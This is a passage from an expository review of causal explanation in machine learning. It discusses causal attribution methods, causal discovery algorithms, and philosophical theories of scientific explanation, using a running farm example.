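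*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts a faster method, integrated gradients, to this problem. The ordinary version starts from a baseline input, such as zero activity in every gene, and moves in a straight line to the cell being explained. At each small step, it multiplies the change in each gene's activity by the slope of the model's output with respect to that gene. A gene's score is the sum of these products along the line, and the scores of all the genes add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the cell and the baseline.

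In the causal version, the movement of a gene depends on its regulators. A small auxiliary model learns to predict each gene from the genes that regulate it. The regulators get credit for the movement it predicts, and the gene keeps the credit for the rest. At each small step, let $m_i$ be the movement of gene $i$, $r_i$ the part of that movement its regulators do not predict, and $s_i$ the slope of the output with respect to the gene. Let $w_{ij}$ be the rise in the predicted activity of gene $j$ for each extra unit of gene $i$. The score is then

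$$R_i = \underbrace{\sum_{\text{steps}} s_i\, r_i}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{\text{steps}} \sum_{j} s_j\, w_{ij}\, m_i}_{\text{indirect}},$$

where $j$ runs over the genes that $i$ regulates. The basic formula passes credit back along one arrow, and an extension passes it back along two.

On a synthetic benchmark, the method ranked features with no causes of their own in almost exactly the order of their true effects. Causal Shapley values were nearly as accurate but took hours to compute, while the new method took minutes. Michiels and colleagues then simulated single cells under a known regulatory network and trained a neural network to predict how far each cell had developed. The extended version of their method ranked the transcription factors driving the simulation higher than any competing method did.

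This test favours the new method, which used the same network that defined the right answers and is designed to move credit upstream. The researchers checked for this problem and found that each cell's scores depended on the transition it was going through. A ranking based on the graph alone could not vary in this way.

Their third test used real immune cells, some treated with interferon-β, a protein that triggers antiviral defences. Nobody knows the true graph for these cells, so the researchers used an approximate one from a database. A separate tool had flagged certain transcription factors as responsive to the treatment. Causal integrated gradients ranked these factors well above other genes. Its enrichment score was two to three times that of ordinary integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. The older methods were better at finding the genes whose activity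 had changed most.

A biologist who wants to know what set off the response would prefer the new ranking. But nobody switched the factors on or off one by one, so the test shows agreement with a database and another algorithm, not with measured effects. Michiels and colleagues recommend experiments on any gene the method picks out.

### Inferring the arrows from data

All of these methods need someone to supply the graph. When nobody knows it, researchers can try to infer it from the data, a process called causal discovery. *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* (Buijsman, 2023) describes two approaches, one based on conditional independence and one on scoring.

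Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, knowing the first doesn't help you predict the second. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts by drawing a line between every pair of variables. It deletes the line between two variables whenever it finds a set of other variables that makes them independent. Next it looks for variables $A$, $B$ and $C$ where $B$ is linked to both $A$ and $C$, but $A$ and $C$ are not linked to each other. If the set that made $A$ and $C$ independent does not include $B$, the arrows must run from $A$ and $C$ into $B$. In the earlier example, breakfast and diabetes are unrelated until someone takes the blood glucose reading into account, so both arrows point at glucose.

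The direction of many arrows remains undecided. The graphs $A \to B \to C$, $A \leftarrow B \leftarrow C$ and $A \leftarrow B \to C$ all imply that $A$ and $C$ are related, and that they are independent given $B$. Researchers call such a group a Markov equivalence class, and no test of independence can distinguish its members, however large the dataset. With only two variables, there is no third variable to condition on, so the researcher needs other assumptions or an experiment to determine the direction.

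A method called IDA lists the effect in every graph of the class. Suppose the system is linear, each variable has variance 1, $A$ and $B$ correlate at 0.6, and $B$ and $C$ correlate at 0.5. The effect of $A$ on $C$ is then 0.3 in the first graph and zero in the other two. Ng and colleagues run the PC algorithm and IDA, average the listed effects and use the averages to weight SHAP scores. With this approach, users do not need to supply a graph, but the average in this example is 0.1, which is wrong in all three graphs.

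Scoring methods search for the graph that best fits the data. In one that Buijsman describes, a separate small neural network predicts each variable from all the others, and the method keeps an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ only if the network for $Y$ uses $X$. Extra arrows never worsen the fit, so the developers have to prune the resulting graph. Another method trains a set of networks for each candidate graph to generate artificial data, then selects the graph whose data are hardest to distinguish from the real data.

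Such methods can return a complete graph with no undecided arrows, but Buijsman stresses that nothing guarantees the arrows are right. He reports that in 100 runs on a single dataset, the data-generating method found one true arrow 54 times and drew it backwards 35 times. It found some of the other true arrows in 92 runs and some in only 4. It also included one false arrow in 95 runs, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that an arrow exists.

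According to Karimi, causal discovery usually assumes that the data include every common cause and that variables are independent only when the graph's structure makes them so. The second assumption, called faithfulness, can fail. In the exercise example, if one unit of exercise made people eat two units more instead of one, the weight gained from food would exactly cancel the weight lost. Exercise and weight would then be uncorrelated, and an algorithm would wrongly delete an arrow. Even when both assumptions hold, Karimi writes, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables.

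The shape of the noise distribution can sometimes show which of two variables causes the other when independence tests cannot. Suppose $Y = X + U$, where $X$ and $U$ are independent and spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$. The leftover $Y - X$ varies by the same amount whatever the value of $X$, but the spread of $X$ depends on $Y$. When $Y$ is close to 2, $X$ has to be close to 1, but when $Y$ is 0, $X$ can be anything from $-1$ to $1$. This asymmetry identifies $X$ as the cause. It disappears when the variables are normally distributed, because the leftover is then independent of the predictor in both directions. LiNGAM, short for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, uses the asymmetry to recover the whole graph when all relationships are linear, the noise is not normal and there are no hidden confounders.

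However researchers obtain a graph, machine learning can also help estimate the strength of an arrow. In double machine learning, one model predicts the outcome from the confounders and a second predicts the treatment from the same confounders. Regressing the first model's errors on the second's removes the confounders' influence. Buijsman cites an oil-spill study that used this method and found that chemical dispersants increased the number and productivity of oil-eating cells, which then broke down more oil. The dispersants helped in salty water but did harm in fresher water. The study comes close to explainability as defined here because it identifies a change, the steps by which it has its effect and the conditions under which it works, although the researchers drew the graph before they estimated anything.

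### Equations taken from a predictive model

One shortcut is to extract structural equations from a network that already predicts well. Researchers write down a small causal model and match its variables to parts of the network. They then change a variable in the small model, make the corresponding change inside the network and check whether the outputs agree. Buijsman describes a test on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in which the task was to determine whether a price lay between two limits. Causal models with at most two intermediate variables matched Alpaca's behaviour in 85 per cent of cases.

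Buijsman argues that equations obtained in this way are only candidate explanations of the phenomenon. They may describe the network's internal dependencies accurately and still be wrong about the world. In equations extracted from the pneumonia model, asthma would lower the risk of death. He also discusses a climate network whose predictions violate the conservation of energy, especially outside the range of its training data. Equations extracted from that network would violate it too. Adding the missing variables to the inputs would not be enough, because a predictive model does not represent how its inputs affect each other.

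He still thinks the extracted equations are a useful starting point for experiments, which seems right. A list of important features can serve the same purpose, but an equation gives a more exact prediction to test.

### Learning effects from simulated worlds

FADO, a method developed by Flaxman and colleagues, does not use a graph. The researchers wrote programs that generate random structural causal models of eleven kinds, including linear models, nonlinear models and models with hidden confounders. From each model, they sampled a table of observations made without interventions, then used the model's equations to calculate how intervening on each feature would affect the target. They trained a neural network with 14.2 million parameters for 150,000 steps to predict these effects from the table alone. Given a new table with up to 15 features, the network estimates every feature's total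 effect in one pass.

The researchers tested it on 500 new simulated systems of each type, with 512 rows of data from each. The table gives the correlation between estimated and true effects.

| Simulated system | FADO | LiNGAM | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise, 5 features | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Linear, non-normal noise, 5 features | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Linear, non-normal noise, 8 features | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
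| Linear, non-normal noise, 13 features | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| Polynomial, 5 features | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Random neural networks, 5 features | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Hidden confounder, 5 features | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Numbers mixed with two-valued features, 5 features | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

LiNGAM performs best where its assumptions hold and poorly on curved relationships. SHAP was not designed to estimate effects, and its low correlations measure how far a feature's importance to a model differs from its influence on the target. The plain correlation between each feature and the target did at least as well as SHAP in every row.

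FADO was tested on the same kinds of system it was trained on, so its results show how well it works when real data resemble the simulations. It ranks effects more reliably than it estimates their size. In one set of simulations, the true effect of a direct cause averaged 1.33, while FADO's estimate averaged 0.66. FADO also performs worse on tables with more features. A version trained on up to 64 features reached a correlation of 0.76 when the graph had few arrows, but only 0.36 when it had many.

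The lower scores with normal noise and hidden confounders reflect a limit on any method that works from observations. FADO is trained to minimize squared error, so it does best by reporting an average over all the simulated systems that could have produced the table. Suppose two variables, $X$ and the target $Y$, are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. If $X$ causes $Y$, raising $X$ from one standard deviation below its mean to one above raises $Y$ by 1.2 standard deviations. If $Y$ causes $X$, the effect is zero. As with the two farms, no amount of observational data can show which case is true, so any method must give the same answer to both. The safest answer is 0.6, halfway between, because its squared error is 0.36 in either case and any other answer has a larger error in one of them.

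Flaxman and colleagues then tested FADO on 124 real randomised trials, where its estimates of the treatment effect correlated with the trials' own results at 0.85. CausalPFN, a similar network built to estimate the effect of one named treatment, reached 0.96. These correlations are impressive for methods with no graph, but the test is easy. Random assignment removes every confounder, and the researchers took the difference between the two groups' average outcomes as the right answer, which anyone can calculate exactly if they know which column holds the treatment.

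The results were worse on data from a marketing experiment, in which a company randomly sent customers either an e-mail about men's merchandise or no e-mail, then recorded who visited its website. The researchers added some misleading columns to the data on 42,613 customers, including a "leak", a noisy copy of the visit record that has the same role as delivered grain. SHAP ranked the leak first, and FADO also gave it a large effect, 1.03, when the true effect was zero. FADO estimated the effect of the e-mail itself at $-0.01$, with an interval from $-0.06$ to $0.09$, although the trial had found an effect of $0.22$, so a company that trusted the estimates would have dropped an e-mail that worked.

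In clean simulations with a handful of variables, FADO had given consequences of the target an effect of almost exactly zero, so the problem appeared as the data became more realistic. It also appeared in data from a laboratory device in which light sources shine on sensors and researchers can measure every true effect. FADO gave its highest score, 0.92, to an infrared sensor with no effect on the outcome, while the blue light, the strongest real cause, scored 0.66. Flaxman and colleagues write that SHAP ranked this sensor first, but their table gives it a SHAP score of 0.14, against 0.69 for the blue light. However, FADO's estimates for the sensors changed a great deal when the researchers resampled the data, so a careful user would have had reason to doubt them.

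### Causal assumptions as a standard

The two-variable example rules out a general method for one kind of question, and other researchers have looked for a broader result. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) sets out a formal theory of explanation, starting from the philosopher David Lewis's view that to explain an event is to summarise its causal history. Flaxman and colleagues summarise the May 2026 version, *Improving causal explanations*, as proving an "Explanatory Impossibility Theorem", under which no method, including SHAP, can meet all of a set of requirements for explanations without making causal assumptions. Someone who rejects one of those requirements can accept the theorem without ruling out such methods. For effects in the world, the two-variable example supports the same conclusion and depends on fewer premises.

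Karimi draws the most sweeping conclusion, that explainable AI is causality in disguise. Karimi sorts the field's questions into six, two each about the data, the model and individual decisions, and proves that the true causal model is enough to answer them all. Karimi also proves that any other causal model, even one that differs in a single equation, must give a wrong answer to at least one of the six. The proof of this second result assumes that for any two different causal models, at least one of the six questions has different answers. The result follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the dispute is about whether people who ask for explanations want answers that precise.

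Afroogh and colleagues give the standard practical reply. They agree that strong explanations need causal evidence, but say that the assumptions about confounders, measurement and the form of the model are often hard to meet in high-dimensional deep learning. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* goes further and says that the assumptions needed to read attributions causally are rarely stated and even more rarely satisfied. With images, researchers first have to find the right variables, because a causal graph of single pixels would explain little.

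Karimi accepts most of this and admits to trading one hard problem for another, but argues that an unreachable standard can still guide research, as the best possible classifier does in prediction. This comparison is weakened by the difficulty of testing causal models. Researchers can tell which of two classifiers is better by trying both on new data from the same source. Comparing two causal models may require an intervention, and researchers often turn to causal discovery because they cannot intervene.

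For practical work, Karimi recommends partial causal models built from what specialists already know, but says correlations may be enough for detecting patterns or biases. Michiels and colleagues tested how errors in such a partial graph affect causal integrated gradients by altering the graph they gave the method. Removing or reversing arrows made the attributions worse, while adding false arrows did almost no harm. This is probably because the auxiliary model can learn that a false arrow has little strength, but cannot learn about an arrow missing from the graph. A biologist who is unsure whether one gene regulates another therefore risks less by drawing the arrow than by leaving it out. Hidden confounders are harder to guard against because the method adds their influence to the direct effect of the genes they act on, and a better auxiliary model would not fix that.

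## What counts as an explanation in science?

Working out which variables cause which takes a lot of effort, and scientists need to do it only if a list of important features leaves something unexplained. Whether it does depends on what counts as an explanation. Philosophers have argued about this since 1948, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published the first detailed modern theory. As Räz notes in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024), no theory has won general agreement since.

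The farm is a useful test case for the rival theories. The importance scores ranked delivered grain first, although it is only a consequence of yield, and gave zero to fertiliser, which raises yield through the nitrogen in the leaves. If one field had done unusually well, would these scores explain why?

### Deriving an event from laws

Hempel held that people understand an event when they see that they should have expected it. In his *deductive-nomological* model ("nomological" roughly means "lawful"), an explanation is an argument whose conclusion describes the event. The premises must be true, the conclusion must follow from them, and the argument must rely on at least one law of nature. An astronomer can explain where Mars is tonight by deriving its position from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and Mars's earlier position and velocity. Where a law holds only with some probability,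 Hempel accepted arguments that make the event highly probable. If penicillin usually cures a streptococcal infection and Jones took penicillin for one, Hempel would say these facts explain his recovery.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes two famous counterexamples to Hempel's account. In one, a flagpole of height $h$ casts a shadow of length $s = h/\tan\theta$ when the sun is at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon. With the sun at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the pole's height explains the shadow's length. We can also use the formula to derive the height from the shadow. This derivation meets all of Hempel's conditions, yet the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. Sawing two metres off the pole would shorten the shadow, but shining a lamp on the end of the shadow would not change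 the pole's height.

In the other counterexample, a man called John Jones regularly takes birth control pills. The generalisation that no man who takes them gets pregnant is true, and it implies that Jones will not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason he won't.

The farm's list of features fails Hempel's test because a ranking is not an argument from which anyone can derive a yield. The trained model comes closer, because anyone can use its formula, $f = 1.5X_2 + 0.5D$, to calculate the expected yield from a field's leaf nitrogen $X_2$ and delivered grain $D$. The formula is not a law of nature, but even if it were, it would not explain the yield, because delivered grain is an effect of yield, just as the shadow is an effect of the flagpole. The demand for an account of how changes spread therefore gets little support from Hempel's theory and much more from the flagpole example,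 where the obvious problem is that the derivation runs from effect to cause.

### Statistical relevance and causal processes

Wesley Salmon first tried to repair the theory with statistics. In his *statistical relevance* model, a property $C$ is relevant to an outcome $B$ in a population $A$ if knowing about $C$ changes the probability of $B$:

$$P(B \mid A, C) \neq P(B \mid A).$$

Birth control pills are relevant to pregnancy among women but not among men, so on Salmon's account they don't explain why John Jones didn't become pregnant. To explain an outcome, a scientist divides the population into groups until no further property changes the probability of the outcome within any group. In one of Salmon's examples, patients with a streptococcal infection fall into two groups with different probabilities of quick recovery: those who take penicillin and have a strain that isn't resistant to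 it, and everyone else. The explanation of one patient's quick recovery consists of the probability for all patients, the probability in each group, and the group the patient belongs to. Salmon did not require a high probability. If only 20 per cent of the treated patients recover quickly, the same information explains both why some of them do and why the others don't.

This theory is the most favourable to machine learning. On the farm, fields with the same prediction $f$ have the same distribution of yields, with an average of $f$ and a variance of 0.5. Within such a group, a field's fertiliser, leaf nitrogen and delivered grain give no further information about its yield. Grouping the fields by their predictions therefore meets Salmon's requirement for the recorded features, although he required it for every property, recorded or not. In *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*,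 Räz (2022) proves the general result that Salmon's groups are equivalent to what statisticians call a minimal sufficient statistic, the most compressed summary of the data that loses nothing relevant to the outcome.

So a good predictive model can supply almost everything Salmon originally required of an explanation. On the farm, however, it would explain the yield by the grain delivered and leave out fertiliser. Salmon had assumed that statistical relevance fully captures causal relationships, but the original farm and the reversed one have exactly the same pattern of relevance.

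By 1984 Salmon had given up defining causes by statistics alone. In his *causal-mechanical* model, an explanation traces the physical processes and interactions that lead to an event. A causal process can carry a mark, as a scuffed baseball stays scuffed while it flies. A moving shadow is not a causal process, because if someone distorts it at one spot, it regains its shape as soon as it moves on. Processes interact when they meet and change each other, as when two colliding cars dent each other.

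An agronomist could apply this idea literally by adding a rare isotope of nitrogen to the fertiliser and looking for it in the leaves. This would trace a physical route that no importance score reveals. But tracing a process does not show which of its properties matter. A scuffed baseball carries its scuff to the window it breaks, but the scuff doesn't explain why the window broke.

### What if things had been different?

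James Woodward's *interventionist* theory deals with relevance more directly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) summarises it, $C$ causes $E$ if some possible intervention on $C$ would change $E$ or its probability. An explanation consists of a generalisation about how the outcome responds to such interventions, and the actual values of the causes. Together, these must imply the outcome and answer what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions.

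Take the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. Its strength is

$$E = \frac{\lambda}{2\pi\epsilon_0 r},$$

where $\lambda$ is the charge per unit of length, $r$ is the distance from the wire and $\epsilon_0$ is a constant. The formula shows that doubling the charge would double the field and that doubling the distance would halve it. Physicists derive it from Coulomb's law, which also lets them work out the field if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a sheet. The wire's colour is irrelevant because repainting it would change nothing. For the same reason, Jones's pills do not explain why he isn't pregnant, and the shadow does not explain the pole.

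Woodward is strict about what counts as an intervention. If a farmer gives some of her fields extra fertiliser to test its effect on yield, her decision has to change the amount of fertiliser and override whatever usually determines it. The decision must affect yield only through the fertiliser, so a machine that waters the field as it spreads would spoil the test. It must also be unrelated to other causes of yield, so she can't choose the sunniest fields. Drawing lots would be a good way to choose.

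Generalisations also differ in their *invariance*, the range of changes under which they remain true. Under Hooke's law, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, which is true until the spring breaks. Newton's law of gravity holds for a much wider range of masses and distances, but it too fails where the effects of general relativity become important.

The farm shows how a more accurate formula can be less invariant. On ordinary records, the model's formula, $1.5X_2 + 0.5D$, has a mean squared error of 0.5. The formula $3X_2$, which describes how leaf nitrogen affects yield, has an error of 1. Suppose the buyer requires the same average delivery from every field, so the farm tops up small harvests from its barn and holds back part of large ones. Because each variable is measured from its average, this is the intervention $do(D = 0)$. The error of $3X_2$ is still 1. The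 model now predicts $1.5X_2$, which differs from the yield by $1.5X_2 + U_Y$, where $U_Y$ is the noise in yield. Leaf nitrogen has variance 5, so the model's mean squared error rises to $1.5^2 \times 5 + 1 = 12.25$.

The buyer's rule replaces the equation for delivered grain and leaves the equations for nitrogen and yield unchanged. Woodward calls this property *modularity*, meaning that each equation describes a separate mechanism that someone could disrupt without disrupting the others. The model's formula is not modular, because its weight on leaf nitrogen depends on both the crop's response to nitrogen and the accuracy of the farm's scales. If better scales cut the variance of the noise in delivered grain from 1 to 0.25, the best formula would become $0.6X_2 + 0.8D$, even though the crop had not changed.

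The list of important features fails Woodward's test because it describes how the model would respond if someone altered its inputs. A list of true total effects would do much better. If one more unit of fertiliser raises yield by 6, that fact and the amount of fertiliser on a field partly explain the field's yield, even if nobody has heard of leaf nitrogen. Woodward's theory therefore supports the demand for causes, but it supports the demand for the steps in between only when somebody asks a question that involves them, such as what fertiliser would do if a disease stopped the plants from taking up nitrogen.

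### Parts, activities and steps

The new mechanists, philosophers who work mostly on biology, where universal laws are rare, hold that an explanation must describe the steps that produce a phenomenon. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver wrote in 2000 that mechanisms consist of *entities* and *activities* organised so that they regularly produce the phenomenon. To explain a nerve impulse, a biologist describes the cell membrane, its channels, the ions on either side and the order in which the channels open and close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug works. By the mechanists' standard, such a trial has not explained the recovery.

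The history of scurvy shows why the missing steps can matter. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) recounts how the naval surgeon James Lind demonstrated in the eighteenth century that lemons cure the disease. The British navy began giving sailors a daily ration, but the remedy still sometimes failed for more than a century. Nobody knew that boiling the juice or storing it in copper tubes made it less effective, or that West Indian limes were a poor substitute for Mediterranean lemons. Nor did anyone know why guinea pigs got scurvy when most other animals did not. Chemists identified vitamin C as the active substance in 1933, and later work showed that the body needs it to make collagen. The discovery explained essentially all of these puzzles and led to cheap synthetic vitamin C.

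Lind answered one what-if question correctly, but he did not know what in the juice produced the effect, so sailors could not rely on his answer when the preparation changed. A farmer who knows only that fertiliser works could face the same problem.

Explainability, as defined at the start, lies between Woodward's minimum and the mechanists' ideal. It requires showing the route by which a change spreads, which a causal graph can do without showing where the parts are or what they look like. Mechanists disagree about how much more detail an explanation needs. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse gives a role to channels that open and close, but it does not specify the molecular machinery that opens them, so Craver calls it a mechanism sketch. Other philosophers reply that leaving out detail can make an explanation better. A ranking of features fails by either standard because it contains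 no activities and does not show what comes before what.

### Understanding as a skill

Someone can also know the cause of something without understanding it. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez quotes the philosopher Henk de Regt's example of a student who correctly says that carbon dioxide causes global warming but cannot say how. To understand global warming, she would need to be able to use a theory or model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect.

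In De Regt's general account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is free of contradictions. Whether a theory is intelligible depends partly on the people using it. In the seventeenth century, physicists found forces intelligible only if they acted by contact. After Newton's success, later physicists treated gravity acting at a distance as a model of intelligibility.

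Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski define the skill more narrowly, as the ability to work out correctly what would have happened if things had been different. An examiner can test that ability without guessing what anyone is thinking. The same kind of test works for feature attributions, at least as aids to understanding the model. Páez reports an experiment in which people saw images with the pixels that had influenced a neural network marked. The markings helped them very little to predict the network's output for new images. In another experiment, people who saw general rules got better at identifying the factor behind a system's advice, but not at predicting its advice in new situations. Both experiments tested whether people understood the system, but a farmer needs to understand her fields, and a list that barely helps her predict the model is unlikely to give her that understanding.

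De Regt's theory only partly supports the demand for an account of how changes spread. Anyone who understands the farm in his sense should be able to reason about changes to it, but the theory that makes this possible need not be causal. Páez, who builds on de Regt, thinks simplified and partly false models can give people enough understanding for many purposes. In science, though, he expects a highly detailed map of the causal relationships.

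### Do neural networks already have explanations?

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that scientists can explain a neural network as they would any other phenomenon. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and when a hospital tried it in practice, it agreed with the experts in 90 per cent of cases.

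Four familiar theories of explanation can be applied to a neural network's classification of an image. Under Hempel's deductive theory, an explanation would list every weight in the network, the values of the image's pixels and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category, and the classification would follow from these. Under his statistical theory, it would cite the training procedure and the data to show that accurate results were probable. Under Salmon's causal theory, it would describe the signals that pass between the network's nodes. A mechanistic explanation would treat the nodes and layers as entities and signalling as an activity.

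No human could follow the complete deduction, but they think that is a separate problem from whether it is an explanation. A conclusion that follows from a law also follows from a hundred other laws that jointly imply that law. Their *indefeasibility thesis* is that added complexity may make an explanation harder to understand but does not stop it from being an explanation. They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into one that people can understand more easily, which is yet another sense of the word.

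Páez rejects all four applications. Hempel explicitly denied that a finite list of particular facts can be a law, and a list of weights is a list of that kind. In the statistical case, Páez objects that Erasmus and colleagues switch from explaining one classification to explaining the network's accuracy. Someone can know that a cat detector is reliable without knowing how it recognised a particular cat. As for the causal theories, the signals between nodes are numbers, so calling them causal processes is only an analogy. Real electrical processes take place in the computer's chips, but Páez sees no way to match them to the network's mathematical steps.

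Páez also argues that nobody can check whether such an explanation is true, because many different settings of the weights would predict equally well. This objection seems weak because, even if the training data don't determine the weights, the developers can read the ones their network actually uses. His point about laws is much stronger, but it matters only to someone who still wants to defend Hempel's model, which he says philosophers now consider to be of only historical interest.

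This argument is about how to explain the network's predictions, not the phenomenon being predicted. Páez himself distinguishes the causes of a prediction from the causes of a real-world phenomenon and discusses only the former. The distinction applies even to a model as simple as the farm's. By the standard of Erasmus and colleagues, its one-line formula gives a complete explanation of each prediction. The formula is also easy to understand, but it doesn't tell the farmer why the field did well.

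Erasmus and colleagues set Woodward's theory aside because they think an explanation need not be deep or satisfying to count as one. Other philosophers start from his theory. David Watson and Luciano Floridi describe an "explanation game" in which players question an algorithm about a prediction and look for answers that best balance accuracy, simplicity and relevance. Stefan Buijsman argued in 2022 that a single counterfactual case is not enough. For example, telling a customer that a higher income would have changed a bank's decision helps only if it suggests a general rule about how the algorithm works.

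In *Causal-Manipulationist Approaches to Explaining Machine Learning*, Durán objects that both accounts aim to show how an algorithm generates an output but do not adequately answer "why" questions. The limitation comes from the user changing the model's inputs, not from Woodward's theory.

Páez makes a related criticism of tools that show a rejected loan applicant which input to change. These tools usually assume that every other input would stay the same. But someone who takes a better-paid job will also have spent less time with their current employer, so the bank's model might reject the application again.

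Boge and Mosig are more hopeful. They agree that the output of an explanation tool is not usually an explanation of the phenomenon, but think it can help scientists find one. In one of their cases, particle physicists trained a network to distinguish the collisions they were looking for from background events. Giving the network extra quantities calculated from the laws of physics hardly improved its performance, but it performed far worse when they statistically removed the information about such quantities from the data. The network had evidently learned to calculate such quantities from the data.

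Physicists can learn something from this result about the information in their data, even if they never learn how the network stores it. To explain the collisions, they also need background knowledge and further evidence that the pattern reflects a real process (Emily Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty"). Boge and Mosig therefore want scientists to turn the output of these tools into hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

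### Explanations without causes

Some good explanations do not mention causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* gives an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, in which someone cannot divide 23 strawberries equally among three friends because 23 is not divisible by three. A detailed history of where each strawberry went would add nothing. The explanation still answers a what-if question, since 24 strawberries would have worked. Several philosophers, including Woodward, have therefore extended the what-if approach to non-causal dependence.

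Buijsman applies this idea to trained models in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*. He argues that a model is a mathematical function. Running it on a computer is a causal process, but people who ask why a model gave some output want to know about the function. They can still ask what the output would have been for a different input, and Woodward's conditions on interventions carry over almost unchanged if "causes" is replaced with "determines".

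The flagpole problem then returns, because mathematical relationships have no built-in direction. Software can calculate the smallest change to the input that would produce a chosen output, so the input seems to depend on the output as much as the other way round. Buijsman answers that programs run in a fixed order and the computer needs the input before it can calculate the output, so explanations run from input to output.

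That is a reasonable answer for the model, but the direction in the model need not match the direction in the phenomenon. On the farm, the computer calculates the yield from the amount of delivered grain, although in the fields the yield comes first. If we treat the model as mathematics, we can make sense of explanations of its output, but we can also see that we learn little about the world from their direction.

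Some mathematical explanations apply to every possible model. Buijsman discusses a theorem about fairness, and a simplified version needs only one line. Suppose that a test for a disease is positive for a share $t$ of carriers and a share $u$ of non-carriers, and that these shares are the same for women and men. If a share $b$ of a group are carriers, the share of that group who test positive is

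$$bt + (1-b)u = u + b(t-u).$$

A test is positive for a fraction $t$ of carriers and a fraction $u$ of non-carriers, among both women and men. If a larger share of women are carriers, a larger share of women will test positive unless $t = u$, in which case the test is useless. With $t = 0.9$ and $u = 0.1$, 50 per cent of a group will test positive if half its members are carriers, and 26 per cent if a fifth are. This explains why engineers can't equalise $t$, $u$ and the overall share of positive results between the groups, and no causal history of a particular test would explain it better.

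Räz's work on statistical relevance offers another kind of explanation without causes. He connects Salmon's groups to the *information bottleneck*, a theory of how neural networks learn. According to this theory, a network first stores more and more information about its inputs, then compresses it, keeping mainly what helps it predict. If the theory is right, it would help explain why networks with enormous numbers of parameters do well on new data when one would expect them to memorise their training examples. Räz calls the resulting notion of explanation "general, mathematical, and subcausal". In his 2024 chapter he wrote that nobody had yet satisfactorily explained why these networks do well on new data. Even a successful explanation of this kind would be about how networks learn, not about the phenomenon behind their data.

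Philosophers have not settled whether all scientific explanations are causal. Magnets and fluids, for example, are made of very different materials, yet they behave in similar ways near their critical points, where one state of matter gives way to another. Physicists explain the similarity with a mathematical technique called renormalisation, which shows that the behaviour depends on features such as the system's symmetries and number of dimensions, while most of the physical details make no difference. The philosopher Robert Batterman regards this explanation as non-causal. Michael Strevens, who holds that all explanations convey causal information, can reply that physicists start with causal details and remove the ones that make no difference.

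Renormalisation shows what makes no difference to a material, while a feature-importance score of zero shows only that a feature makes no difference to the model.

These cases count against the claim that science always needs causes, and against Karimi's view that every question people bring to explainable AI is ultimately causal. A physicist who asks why magnets and fluids behave alike, or an engineer who asks why no test meets three standards of fairness, may get a complete answer without tracing how one change leads to another. Neither answer would help someone who wants to know what will happen if she changes one part of a system. The formula for the test gives the number of people who will test positive when 20 per cent are carriers, but it cannot show what would reduce the share of carriers to 10 per cent.

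## Why do social scientists separate explaining from predicting?

Social scientists use statistical models both to find out what causes an outcome and to predict it. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) argues that these are separate tasks that call for different variables, methods and tests, even when researchers start from the same data. Many social scientists, however, assume that a model that does the first well must also do the second well.

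Shmueli defines *explanatory modelling* as using statistical models to test causal explanations. A researcher starts with a theory about abstract concepts such as trust or poverty, chooses measurable stand-ins for them, and uses the data to test whether one causes another. *Predictive modelling* means applying a model or algorithm to data to predict new observations. The predictive modeller is interested in the measured variables themselves and can use any formula that predicts well.

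Shmueli also conjectures that social scientists almost always test their causal hypotheses with models of association, usually regressions on observational data. They justify this by saying that the theory supplies the causality. If so, readers can interpret a regression coefficient in a sociology journal as an effect only if the causal graph behind it is right, much as with the importance scores on the farm. Calling a model explanatory describes the researcher's aim, which the model may not achieve.

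### How the aim changes the model

One study of 461 eBay coin auctions tried to explain the final price. It left out the number of bidders, although this probably affects the price, because it depends on the bidders' own choices and would have confused the causal analysis. Someone forecasting the price before an auction opens also has to leave it out, but only because nobody knows it yet. Halfway through the auction, the forecaster can count the bidders so far and should use that count.

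Shmueli takes another example from a contest that Netflix announced in 2006. It offered $1 million for predicting film ratings at least 10 per cent more accurately than Netflix's own system. A team in the eventual winning group found that knowing which films a person had chosen to rate improved its predictions, whatever the ratings were. Information about actors and directors did not improve the team's best models, but a researcher would almost certainly need it to explain why people like certain films.

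The winners also blended many models into one, which usually improves predictions but makes it hard to connect the result to a theory. Predictive modellers often use shrinkage, which pulls coefficients towards zero to make predictions more stable. Explanatory modellers avoid it because it biases the coefficients they want to know.

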